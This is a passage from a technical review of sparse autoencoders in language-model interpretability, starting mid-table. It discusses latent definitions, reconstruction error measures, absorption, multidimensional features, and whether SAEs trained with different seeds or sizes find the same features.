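| B | (−1, 1) | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
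| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 4 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | (2.4, 3.2) |

The SAE represents this activation as latent C at strength 4. The reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), the error is (1, 0.5), and the loss is 1.25 + 2 × 4, or 9.25. Latents A and B could have reconstructed the activation perfectly, with strengths of 3.4 and 3.7, but the loss would have been 14.2. Training on this objective therefore favors a shorter description with some error over a longer, exact one.

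The penalty also makes active latents weaker than they should be. At strength 5, C would have given (3, 4), which is closer to the input. Newer designs avoid most of this shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE keeps every score above a threshold that it learns for each latent. With no bias, a TopK SAE with *k* = 1 or a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 1 would leave C at 5 and cut the squared error from 1.25 to 0.25.

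Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and the one they studied most closely had 4,096 latents. They chose this simple encoder partly because more thorough search methods might find features that the model itself can't access. An exact search for the sparsest description is far too slow for the model to be doing anything like it, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer.

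### The results that launched the method

The SAE only produces numbers, and people still have to work out what each latent means. One of the clearest examples from Bricken and colleagues is a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. SAE training used no information about effects on the model's output, so the match between what activates the latent and what it affects is independent evidence that the latent has something to do with how the model works.

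No neuron matched the Arabic latent. The neuron with the most similar activations responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part. A second SAE, trained on another transformer with a different random initialization, had a latent whose activations correlated with the Arabic latent's at 0.91. Bricken and colleagues say they picked these examples because they were easy to analyse, so the examples show that such latents exist but not that they are typical.

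In human ratings of interpretability, the median latent scored 12 out of 14, compared with 0 for the median neuron. The raters saw examples from across each unit's range of activations, not just the strongest ones, which makes the result more convincing than a test based only on top examples. But the model had only one layer and was very weak, and a unit can be easy to interpret even if the model doesn't use it.

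In 2024, Templeton and other Anthropic researchers applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers increased its activation far beyond the normal range, the model produced text saying it was the bridge. Some latents were active on deception or dangerous subjects, though the researchers warned against concluding much from the existence of these latents.

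In the same work, the dictionaries left up to about 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The model could list every borough of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had a latent depended largely on how often it occurred in the data.

### Four things that "feature" can mean

Most papers on SAEs call the latents "features", and the same papers often use that word for other things. Suppose a researcher finds a latent that fires on the word "August" in questions such as "What month is six months after August?" At least four different things could be the August feature:

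| Meaning | In this example | What would establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A latent | One numbered unit in one SAE | Training the SAE |
| A direction | A line in activation space that separates August from other months | A probe that can read it |
| A property of the input | The text mentions August | Reading the text |
| A variable the model computes with | Whatever later layers use to find the answer | Changing it and getting the predicted answer |

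A latent can differ from the property it seems to represent. The Arabic latent does not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a second Arabic latent fires on exactly those instances, so neither latent alone matches the property "Arabic script".

The difference between a direction and a variable is harder to see. Many models arrange the months in order around a circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and only then converting 14 into February. It does not move halfway round the circle, as the arrangement might suggest.

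They showed this by copying activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant part of layer 18 from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activations from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14 or 114. Across tests like this second one, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and the swap never made it name a month. At layer 18, the model also distinguishes 9 from 21, although both lead to September.

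So the August latent might accurately describe the input and a direction, but still leave out the variable that does the adding. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. The model reuses these neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

Bricken and colleagues left open whether models really consist of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. They did take the similar latents in two separately trained models as a sign that features exist beyond any one model. But the latents could also be similar because both models learned from the same text.

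### How much of the activation is missing

The usual measure of what an SAE captures is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of |*x* − *x′*|²) / (average of |*x* − mean of *x*|²)

The subtracted fraction is the unexplained variance. In the worked example, if the mean activation were zero, this fraction would be about 5%, which is the error of 1.25 divided by the activation's squared length of 25.25.

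An SAE can score very well on this measure and still miss a lot, because a few outsized coordinates in the residual stream can make a single direction account for nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the error with and without that direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

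The dominant direction holds about 99.89% of the variance in that model, and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly. The other directions share the remaining 0.11%, so a third of their variance accounts for only about 0.04 percentage points of the overall score. But variance measures how far activations spread out, and the outsized values can be much the same whatever the text is about. Most of what varies with the meaning of the text may therefore be in the 0.11%.

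Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs did not explain 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, depending on the model. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards cut this error by a third in Qwen, but by less than 5% in the other models they tried. Their SAEs were fairly small, with four latents for each dimension of the residual stream. In Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was only about twice the reported error.

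Even where no single direction dominates, more explained variance doesn't guarantee a better SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), some SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in artificial data, although one had found only 3 of the 3,200 true features. *ReSAE* (2026) tested a variant that removes a linearly predictable part of the activations before training the SAE. On Pythia-1.4B, the variant explained 78% to 86% of the variance, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. But when reconstructions replaced the activations of several layers at once, the model predicted text better with the variant than with ordinary SAEs.

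The average reconstruction error can also hide which inputs the autoencoder reconstructs worst. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that texts unlike the training data take more latents to describe and often have a larger reconstruction error. A model's behaviour is also hardest to predict on these texts.

### What the missing part costs the model

To find out whether the missing part matters, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the real activation and let the model carry on from there. They often report the result as

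loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with the activation set to zero − original loss)

Lucius Bushnaq, who co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues, has argued that this figure makes SAEs look much better than they are. Setting the whole residual stream to zero halfway through a model ruins its predictions, so the denominator is huge and almost anything scores above 90%. For example, if the loss is 2 originally, 3 with the SAE, and 13 with the activation set to zero, the SAE recovers 91% of the loss, even though the probability the model typically gives to the right token has fallen from 0.135 to 0.05.

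Bushnaq suggests instead estimating how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as badly as the one with the SAE inserted. The amount can be surprisingly small, because each further drop in a well-trained model's loss takes much more compute. If ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.3, an SAE that raises the loss from 2 to 2.3 cancels the benefit of 90% of the training compute, even though the loss recovered is 97%.

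By this measure, the best SAE Bushnaq knew of had 16 million latents and was trained by OpenAI on GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bushnaq guessed that most other SAEs would score between 1% and 10%, or lower. These figures are for one SAE in one layer. Following a computation through the whole model requires SAEs in many layers, and their errors may add up.

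Other researchers accepted most of this. Some already preferred to compare SAEs with a baseline that sets the activation to its average, which harms the model's performance less than setting it to zero, or to report the increase in loss directly. Their main reservation was that converting the loss to compute requires a reliable curve of loss against compute for similar models, which is hard to get.

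A large compute penalty also doesn't mean that the latents are wrong. The last nine tenths of training compute may mostly go toward learning rare facts and fine distinctions, and a dictionary could describe the common features well without them. Reconstruction also can't be the only goal. The layer's own neurons already reconstruct it perfectly, and people built SAEs because they found those neurons hard to interpret.

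### What the error is made of

If an SAE has not yet learned some features, a larger one might learn them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of this in the error. They reasoned that a missing feature with its own direction leaves its whole contribution in the error, and a linear function of the activation can approximately recover it. An error with no such structure should be hard to predict.

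A sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) error is the difference between an activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it, and it can be partly predicted from the activation. Linear functions were fitted on 150,000 of about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested on the rest. They predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

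This divides the error into a linear part, which the activation predicts, and a nonlinear part, which it doesn't. The linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, as it would if it contained features missing from the smaller dictionaries. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size when the number of active latents was held fixed. If this trend continues, enlarging the dictionary will never remove the nonlinear part. This is compatible with an earlier finding by OpenAI researchers that the error levelled off above zero as dictionary size increased.

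Engels and colleagues tested whether the two parts differ. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. A more thorough encoder reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Both parts worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

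Some of the nonlinear error, however, could come from the encoder's mistakes rather than from an unknown kind of structure in the activations. The SAE's output predicts half of the variance in this error, though the researchers caution that this is partly because the error is defined using that output.

### Features with more than one dimension

An SAE describes everything with single directions, so it may struggle with a feature that needs two or more. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define which features really do. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it in either of two ways:

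- The two parts are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example, if knowing one tells you nothing about the other.
- The two parts never occur together. Breeds of dog could work this way, with a separate direction for each breed.

A circle fails both tests. On the unit circle centered at the origin, a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical coordinate to be 0, so the two aren't independent, and at most points both are active. In practice, features meet the definition to varying degrees, and Engels and colleagues score how close a feature comes to splitting.

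They found circles by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each lay around a circle in order. To test whether models use such circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts like "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set everything else in that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

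The circle therefore carries the identity of the day to later layers, which is compatible with Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama does the sum itself with ordinary numbers. Having a circle doesn't show that a model can answer the weekday questions, since GPT-2 has one for weekdays too but got only 8 of the 49 questions right.

How an SAE represents a curve depends on how many latents it can use for it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that an SAE could use a small fixed group of latents that together span the curve, or give each stretch of the curve its own latent. They trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found a messy mixture of the two. On the curve for years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade. The reconstruction preserved the shape of the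 curve, but nobody could have inferred that shape from any one latent's label.

This would also help explain why turning a single latent up often works badly, because the push follows a straight line and leaves the curve. It isn't clear how far the explanation extends. Besides days, months and years, Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features with several dimensions, and they couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

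The curve may also partly reflect how researchers interpret the activations, rather than how the model uses them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the model uses the positions between days. They moved an early-layer activation around the weekday circle at constant speed and watched the output. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states.

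The gaps between days on the circle might represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but they were at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

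A dictionary with one latent per day might therefore be a fairly accurate description of weekdays. The result may not carry over to things that vary continuously. Bhalla and colleagues found that the model's descriptions of temperature and its names for colours changed smoothly as they moved activations along those curves. But Gupta and colleagues warn that smooth output can be misleading, since steering near the end of the model gave smooth changes even for weekdays.

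### Features that no dictionary can hold

SAEs fall short of a perfect dictionary, and Bushnaq has argued that one needn't exist. In Bushnaq's example, a model stores a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space, where each dimension is an attribute such as size or furriness. Some of the model's circuits read the direction for a particular animal, perhaps to recall a fact about elephants. Others read an attribute, for example to work out whether someone with allergies is at risk. The model therefore uses both the animals and the attributes as variables in its computation.

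The three latents from the worked example can show the difficulty. Call A "large", B "furry" and C "bear", and let the activation for a bear be (3, 4). A circuit that reads the "bear" direction gets 5, one that reads "large" gets 3, and one that reads "furry" gets 4. A dictionary has several ways to describe this activation:

| Description | Large | Furry | Bear | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
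| The animal only | 0 | 0 | 5 | (3, 4) |
| The attributes only | 3 | 4 | 0 | (3, 4) |
| Everything at the value the circuits read | 3 | 4 | 5 | (6, 8) |
| Everything at half that value | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | (3, 4) |

Only the third row gets all the variables right, but its reconstruction is twice as large as it should be. The other three rows reconstruct the activation perfectly but give the wrong value for at least one variable that the model uses. A sparsity penalty would favour the first row, in which the "furry" latent is inactive on a furry animal. This resembles what researchers call absorption.

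Several researchers objected that the attributes are the real units. If a bear is just a sum of attributes, the model has no separate concept of a bear and couldn't represent a bear with arbitrary other attributes. A good dictionary should then contain only the attributes. Bushnaq replied that this makes the circuits for particular animals unreadable, since each would connect to fifty attributes instead of one animal. The objection would also justify stopping at neurons, because every feature of a layer is some combination of neurons.

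A different objection is that a dictionary can be useful without matching the model's own variables. If a model represents "red" and "square" separately and an SAE learns "red square", people have still learned which concepts are present. That seems right for someone who wants to know what a model represents, but such a dictionary is less helpful for explaining how the model reaches an answer, because the connections between latents would be more complicated than the computation itself.

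The argument shows only that such cases are possible. Bushnaq guesses that they are common, because a model contains many circuits and nothing forces them all to share one set of directions. Arithmetic with months offers some support, since Llama uses August both as a place on a circle and as the number 8. But these uses occur at different points in the computation, so a separate dictionary could describe each one. Bushnaq proposes starting with the weights, breaking them up into simple circuits, and taking as features whatever those circuits read and write.

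## Whether different autoencoders find the same features

In Bushnaq's example of the bear, several dictionaries reconstruct the same activation equally well. If real activations leave that much choice, an SAE's latents may depend on things that have nothing to do with the model. One is the seed, the number that determines the SAE's random starting weights. Another is the number of latents. This suggests an argument that latents are partly a product of the tool:

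1. If latents are the model's own features, SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same latents, whatever their seed or size.
2. They often find different ones.
3. So the latents partly reflect the SAE.

The first step may not hold, because two SAEs could find different latents that are all genuine. Whether the second holds depends on the type of SAE and on what counts as "the same".

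### The same data with a different seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so the researchers first paired them across SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Chance can't explain similarities that high, since two random directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.15.

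Only 42% of the latents were shared. With 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Low overlap between SAEs doesn't prove that the latents they don't share are artefacts. Suppose a model had 100,000 equally important features and each SAE found a random 32,768 of them. Two SAEs would share only 33% of their latents, even though all of them were genuine. But most latents would then turn up again after a few more seeds. If selection were random in this way and any two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, only about 1% of one SAE's latents would be missing from all of eight others (0.58⁸). Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% were missing from the other eight. So some latents recur reliably, while others almost never do. Artefacts could produce this pattern, but so could a long tail of rare but real features.

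Many of the unmatched latents had good explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Anyone who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the legal citation feature.

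Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) had found much more agreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they matched 94% of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Their SAEs used a ReLU with a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that the type of SAE affects overlap. They also found that overlap fell as they added latents or allowed more of them to be active, and rose with longer training.

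Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this in more detail. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. The average was about 75%. They also compared several types of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% |
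| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most reproducible type of autoencoder is also the worst at reconstruction. More training improves reproducibility, but in the main TopK setting the share of latents that almost never recur levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

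### Latents that don't recur

Unstable latents, which almost never recur, seem to matter less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 then predicted text. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents fire less often, but removing the unstable ones still did much less harm. Unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

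An unstable latent may still describe something real about the model, even though its particular direction depends on the random seed. Suppose one dictionary has three latents at right angles to each other, and another has a latent midway between them. Its cosine with each of the three is 0.58, so it matches none of them, yet the three together reconstruct it perfectly. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. The unstable latents of one run mostly lay in the same part of activation space as those of another run, although the individual directions differed.

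The stable latents seem to depend on what the model has learned. When the researchers repeated the autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply.

The argument that features depend on the random seed is therefore weaker for common latents, which account for most of the reconstruction, and stronger for rare ones. This is a problem for anyone using an SAE to look for rare behaviour.

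### What a larger dictionary changes

Dictionary size raises a different problem. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on GPT-2 and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching.

Adding a latent from the larger SAE improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction if the smaller SAE lacks what the latent represents, and worsens it if the smaller SAE already has an equivalent, because the same thing is then counted twice. Some latents improved reconstruction and others worsened it. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in the SAE with 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 22% higher on inputs where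 the "make sure" latent was active. Adding all the latents that it lacked cut its error by almost 10%.

This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but the features they list can still be correct. A more serious problem is that larger dictionaries also replace old latents with different ones.

Autoencoders of different sizes can find different features because of splitting, where one latent in a smaller dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation latent that may split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. If the model uses the general category, the larger dictionary obscures it, although someone who knows all the specific latents can still recombine them.

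A single latent can also represent a combination of features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so it uses only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though "blue square" adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

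To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and represented each of the 49,152 original latents with about four of them. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2.

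This is good evidence that many latents share parts. It is weaker evidence that they are *only* combinations, because the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in their directions. The unexplained variance may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Even if a direction can be fully decomposed, the model might still use it as a unit, as with the animals in Bushnaq's example.

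### Why a latent for S can miss "short"

Splitting is visible because the general latent disappears. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains and seems to work, but it fails to activate on some inputs where it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found this using a task with known answers, naming a word's first letter.

Researchers prompted the model Gemma-2-2B to spell out first letters, recorded its activations on the words, and trained a probe to detect each letter. They then looked for SAE latents that detected the same letters as the probes. One latent in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe detected the S in that word and the model could spell it.

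A different latent, for the word "short", fired instead. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Ablating it strongly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. Ablating it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, so on that word the "short" latent was providing the first-letter information in place of the main latent.

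The SAE's training objective rewards this. Let *a* be the direction for "starts with S" and *b* the direction for "short". Suppose both have length 1, are at right angles, and are present at strength 1. The activation is then *a* + *b*, and its length is √(1² + 1²), or 1.41. There are two ways to reconstruct it exactly:

- with one latent along *a* and one along *b*, each at strength 1, for a total activation of 2
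- with a single latent along *a* + *b*, at strength 1.41

If the SAE is trained with a penalty on total activation, using the single latent lowers that penalty. It also helps a TopK SAE, because it takes up one of the allowed latents instead of two and leaves the other free to represent something else.

Take 100 tokens, of which 5 are "short" and 20 are other words beginning with S:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
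| --- | --- | --- |
| Total activation on the 20 other words | 20 | 20 |
| Total activation on the 5 cases of "short" | 10 | 7.1 |
| Total activation | 30 | 27.1 |
| Latents active on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries have two latents and reconstruct everything perfectly, so the objective always favours absorption. The absorbing dictionary can reconstruct perfectly because "short" never occurs without its first letter. If *b* sometimes occurred alone, a dictionary with only *a* and *a* + *b* would reconstruct it badly. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model, where an SAE learned four independent features perfectly but showed absorption once one feature occurred only alongside another. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that both the penalty and TopK favour absorption over separate latents.

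Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent does not activate at all and a single other latent clearly activates in its place.

Absorption probably isn't the main reason why different seeds produce different features. Paulo and Belrose point out that allowing more active latents reduces both absorption and the overlap between seeds. Longer training increases both. Absorption can still occur when seeds find the same features, because the same training objective favors it in every run.

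### What "the same feature" could mean

All of these comparisons need a rule for when two latents match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three:

- **Decoder similarity** is the cosine between the directions that the two latents add to the reconstruction.
- **Activation similarity** measures whether they fire on the same inputs and with the same relative strength. If *h* and *k* are their activations, it is the average of *hk* divided by √(average of *h*² × average of *k*²).
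- **Causal similarity** compares how the model's output changes when one removes each latent's contribution.

They roughly correspond to three of the meanings of "feature": a direction, a property of the input, and a variable the model uses.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder and activation similarity can disagree completely, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose the activations all lie along one direction at varying strengths. One latent could fire for strengths up to 2 and another for strengths above 2. Their decoder similarity is 1, because they share a direction, but their activation similarity is 0, because they never fire together. If two directions at right angles always occur together at equal strength, and each has its own latent, the two latents have a decoder similarity of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

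The causal similarity of two latents depends on both their firing patterns and what later layers do with their directions. If those layers act linearly, causal similarity equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two directions' effects on the output. Under this formula, two latents that never fire together have a causal similarity of 0, even if they have the same effect on the output when they fire. Nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects if the part they share doesn't affect the output.

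The choice matters for absorption. Comparing the two dictionaries from the example with "short" gives these values:

| Without absorption | With absorption | Decoder similarity | Activation similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Starts with S" | "Starts with S", but silent on "short" | 1 | 0.89 |
| "Short" | "Short" and "starts with S" combined | 0.71 | 1 |

Both pairs pass the usual threshold of 0.7 on both measures. A researcher would conclude that the dictionaries share all their latents, even though the latent for S fires on "short" in only one of them. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so a latent that mixes two features equally barely counts as a match for either. Published overlap figures may therefore overstate how similar the latents' meanings are across dictionaries.

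Suvorikova and colleagues propose measuring partial matches instead. Their method distributes each latent's activity among the latents of the other dictionary to minimize the total mismatch. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, two latents, one from each dictionary, fired on "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 99% of the first latent's activity to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's activity. A rule that labels pairs only as matched or unmatched would hide that difference. In three larger models, the weakest latents, which together had only about 10% of the total activity, accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch between seeds. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the rare latents are the least reproducible.

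### The reply from atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept that different SAEs find different features but deny that this is evidence against real features. Their theory assumes that every activation is a sum of a few basic features, or atoms, with at most *K* atoms per activation and a separate direction for each atom.

Peng and colleagues prove that if the strengths of the atoms vary freely enough, the atoms are the best possible dictionary in two respects. No dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than *K* active latents, and any dictionary with fewer latents than there are atoms needs at least 2*K* active latents for some activations.

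The nine latents for coloured shapes describe every shape with one active latent instead of two, which seems to contradict this, but they work only if colour and shape always have the same relative strength. If "blue" can be twice as strong as "square" in one activation and half as strong in another, no single "blue square" direction fits both. How often the sparsity penalty produces false combinations therefore depends partly on how much relative strengths vary in real models.

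Real SAEs have far fewer latents than a model might have atoms. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. An SAE with *m* latents recovers every atom that satisfies

*p* ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*)

Here *p* is the share of inputs that contain the atom, *T*(*m*) is the sum of these shares over all atoms except the *m* most common, and *C* is a constant. The SAE must allow the right number of active latents and come close to the lowest possible error. The basic version also assumes that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other, but a second theorem covers general features and their special cases.

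As *m* grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks, so larger dictionaries should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones. On this view, SAEs differ because they recover different numbers of atoms from the same list, ordered from most to least common. But the guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, a dictionary 32 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 6 times as many atoms. In the researchers' simulations, SAEs recovered far more than the guaranteed number.

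Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models:

- Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. Of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% in one model and 69% in the other had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. By activation, the figures were 60% and 66%.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal components, a standard alternative to SAEs, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%.
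- Large enough SAEs should have both general latents and their special cases. The researchers tested this on word prefixes, places and biological species. On average, SAEs with at least 65,536 latents were best at every level of generality.

The third prediction implies that general latents lost to splitting or absorption should eventually return. For words beginning with "a", they did. The table shows how often the best latent for "a" fired on four groups of these words:

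| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The larger SAE also had more latents active at once, 128 instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the dip disappeared, so it seems to have been caused by too few active latents rather than by the size of the dictionary.

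That could also explain the conflict with Leask and colleagues, whose SAEs had about 35 to 44 active latents whatever their size. Leask and colleagues see the latents in large SAEs as combinations of those in small ones. Peng and colleagues think the small SAEs' latents are the mixtures, or "molecules", and that they separate as dictionaries grow. For example, one latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents fired on the word "transform", electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had a separate latent for each. But Peng and colleagues used the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms, so the example can't show that those latents are atoms.

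Allowing more active latents may not fully solve the problem. In Chanin and colleagues' SAEs, it made the first-letter latents miss fewer words but fire on more words that start with other letters, and no setting did as well as the probe. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, it made latents less reproducible across seeds.

The two sides also interpret similar numbers differently. Paulo and Belrose take 30% to 42% overlap between seeds as evidence against a universal set of features, while Peng and colleagues take 26% to 59% overlap between datasets as evidence for shared atoms. Both can be partly right, because the overlap is far higher than chance would produce but too low to treat a single dictionary as the model's list of features.

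### From embedding models to chat models

Peng and colleagues tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can compare texts by meaning. A chat model's later layers compute with the activations that an SAE describes, but an embedding is its model's final output, so finding an atom in it cannot show that the model computes with that atom.

The assumption that activations are sums of a few atoms may also fit chat models less well. In language models, part of the SAE error doesn't shrink as dictionaries grow, and a few outsized coordinates can dominate the variance. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next place to test their predictions. Three results there would make a strong case for chat models:

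- The same latents recur across dictionary sizes at several layers, and also across seeds.
- General latents stop missing special cases such as "short", without firing on more of the wrong words.
- Changing a recurring latent changes the model's answers as its description predicts.

The last is essential, since a latent could recur only because the same patterns appear in every SAE's training text. Peng and colleagues found about 11,000 matching latents in the largest SAEs for their two embedding models, or 8% of each dictionary. They see this as a possible sign of universal atoms, but both SAEs were trained on the same texts.

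### Training autoencoders to agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely test whether SAEs agree across training runs. With suitable choices, they reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between the matched latents of TopK SAEs. This does not mean that the SAEs shared 80% of their latents, because the average would also be 0.80 if 60% matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5.

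A method can also give consistent results without finding any features. Principal component analysis, for example, always gives the same directions for the same data. A method that makes SAEs more consistent must therefore also keep their reconstructions accurate and their latents meaningful.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to recur. After brief further training, the dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on standard benchmarks. This method avoids the usual trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but it requires training several SAEs first. Some latents became less reproducible during the additional training, which suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

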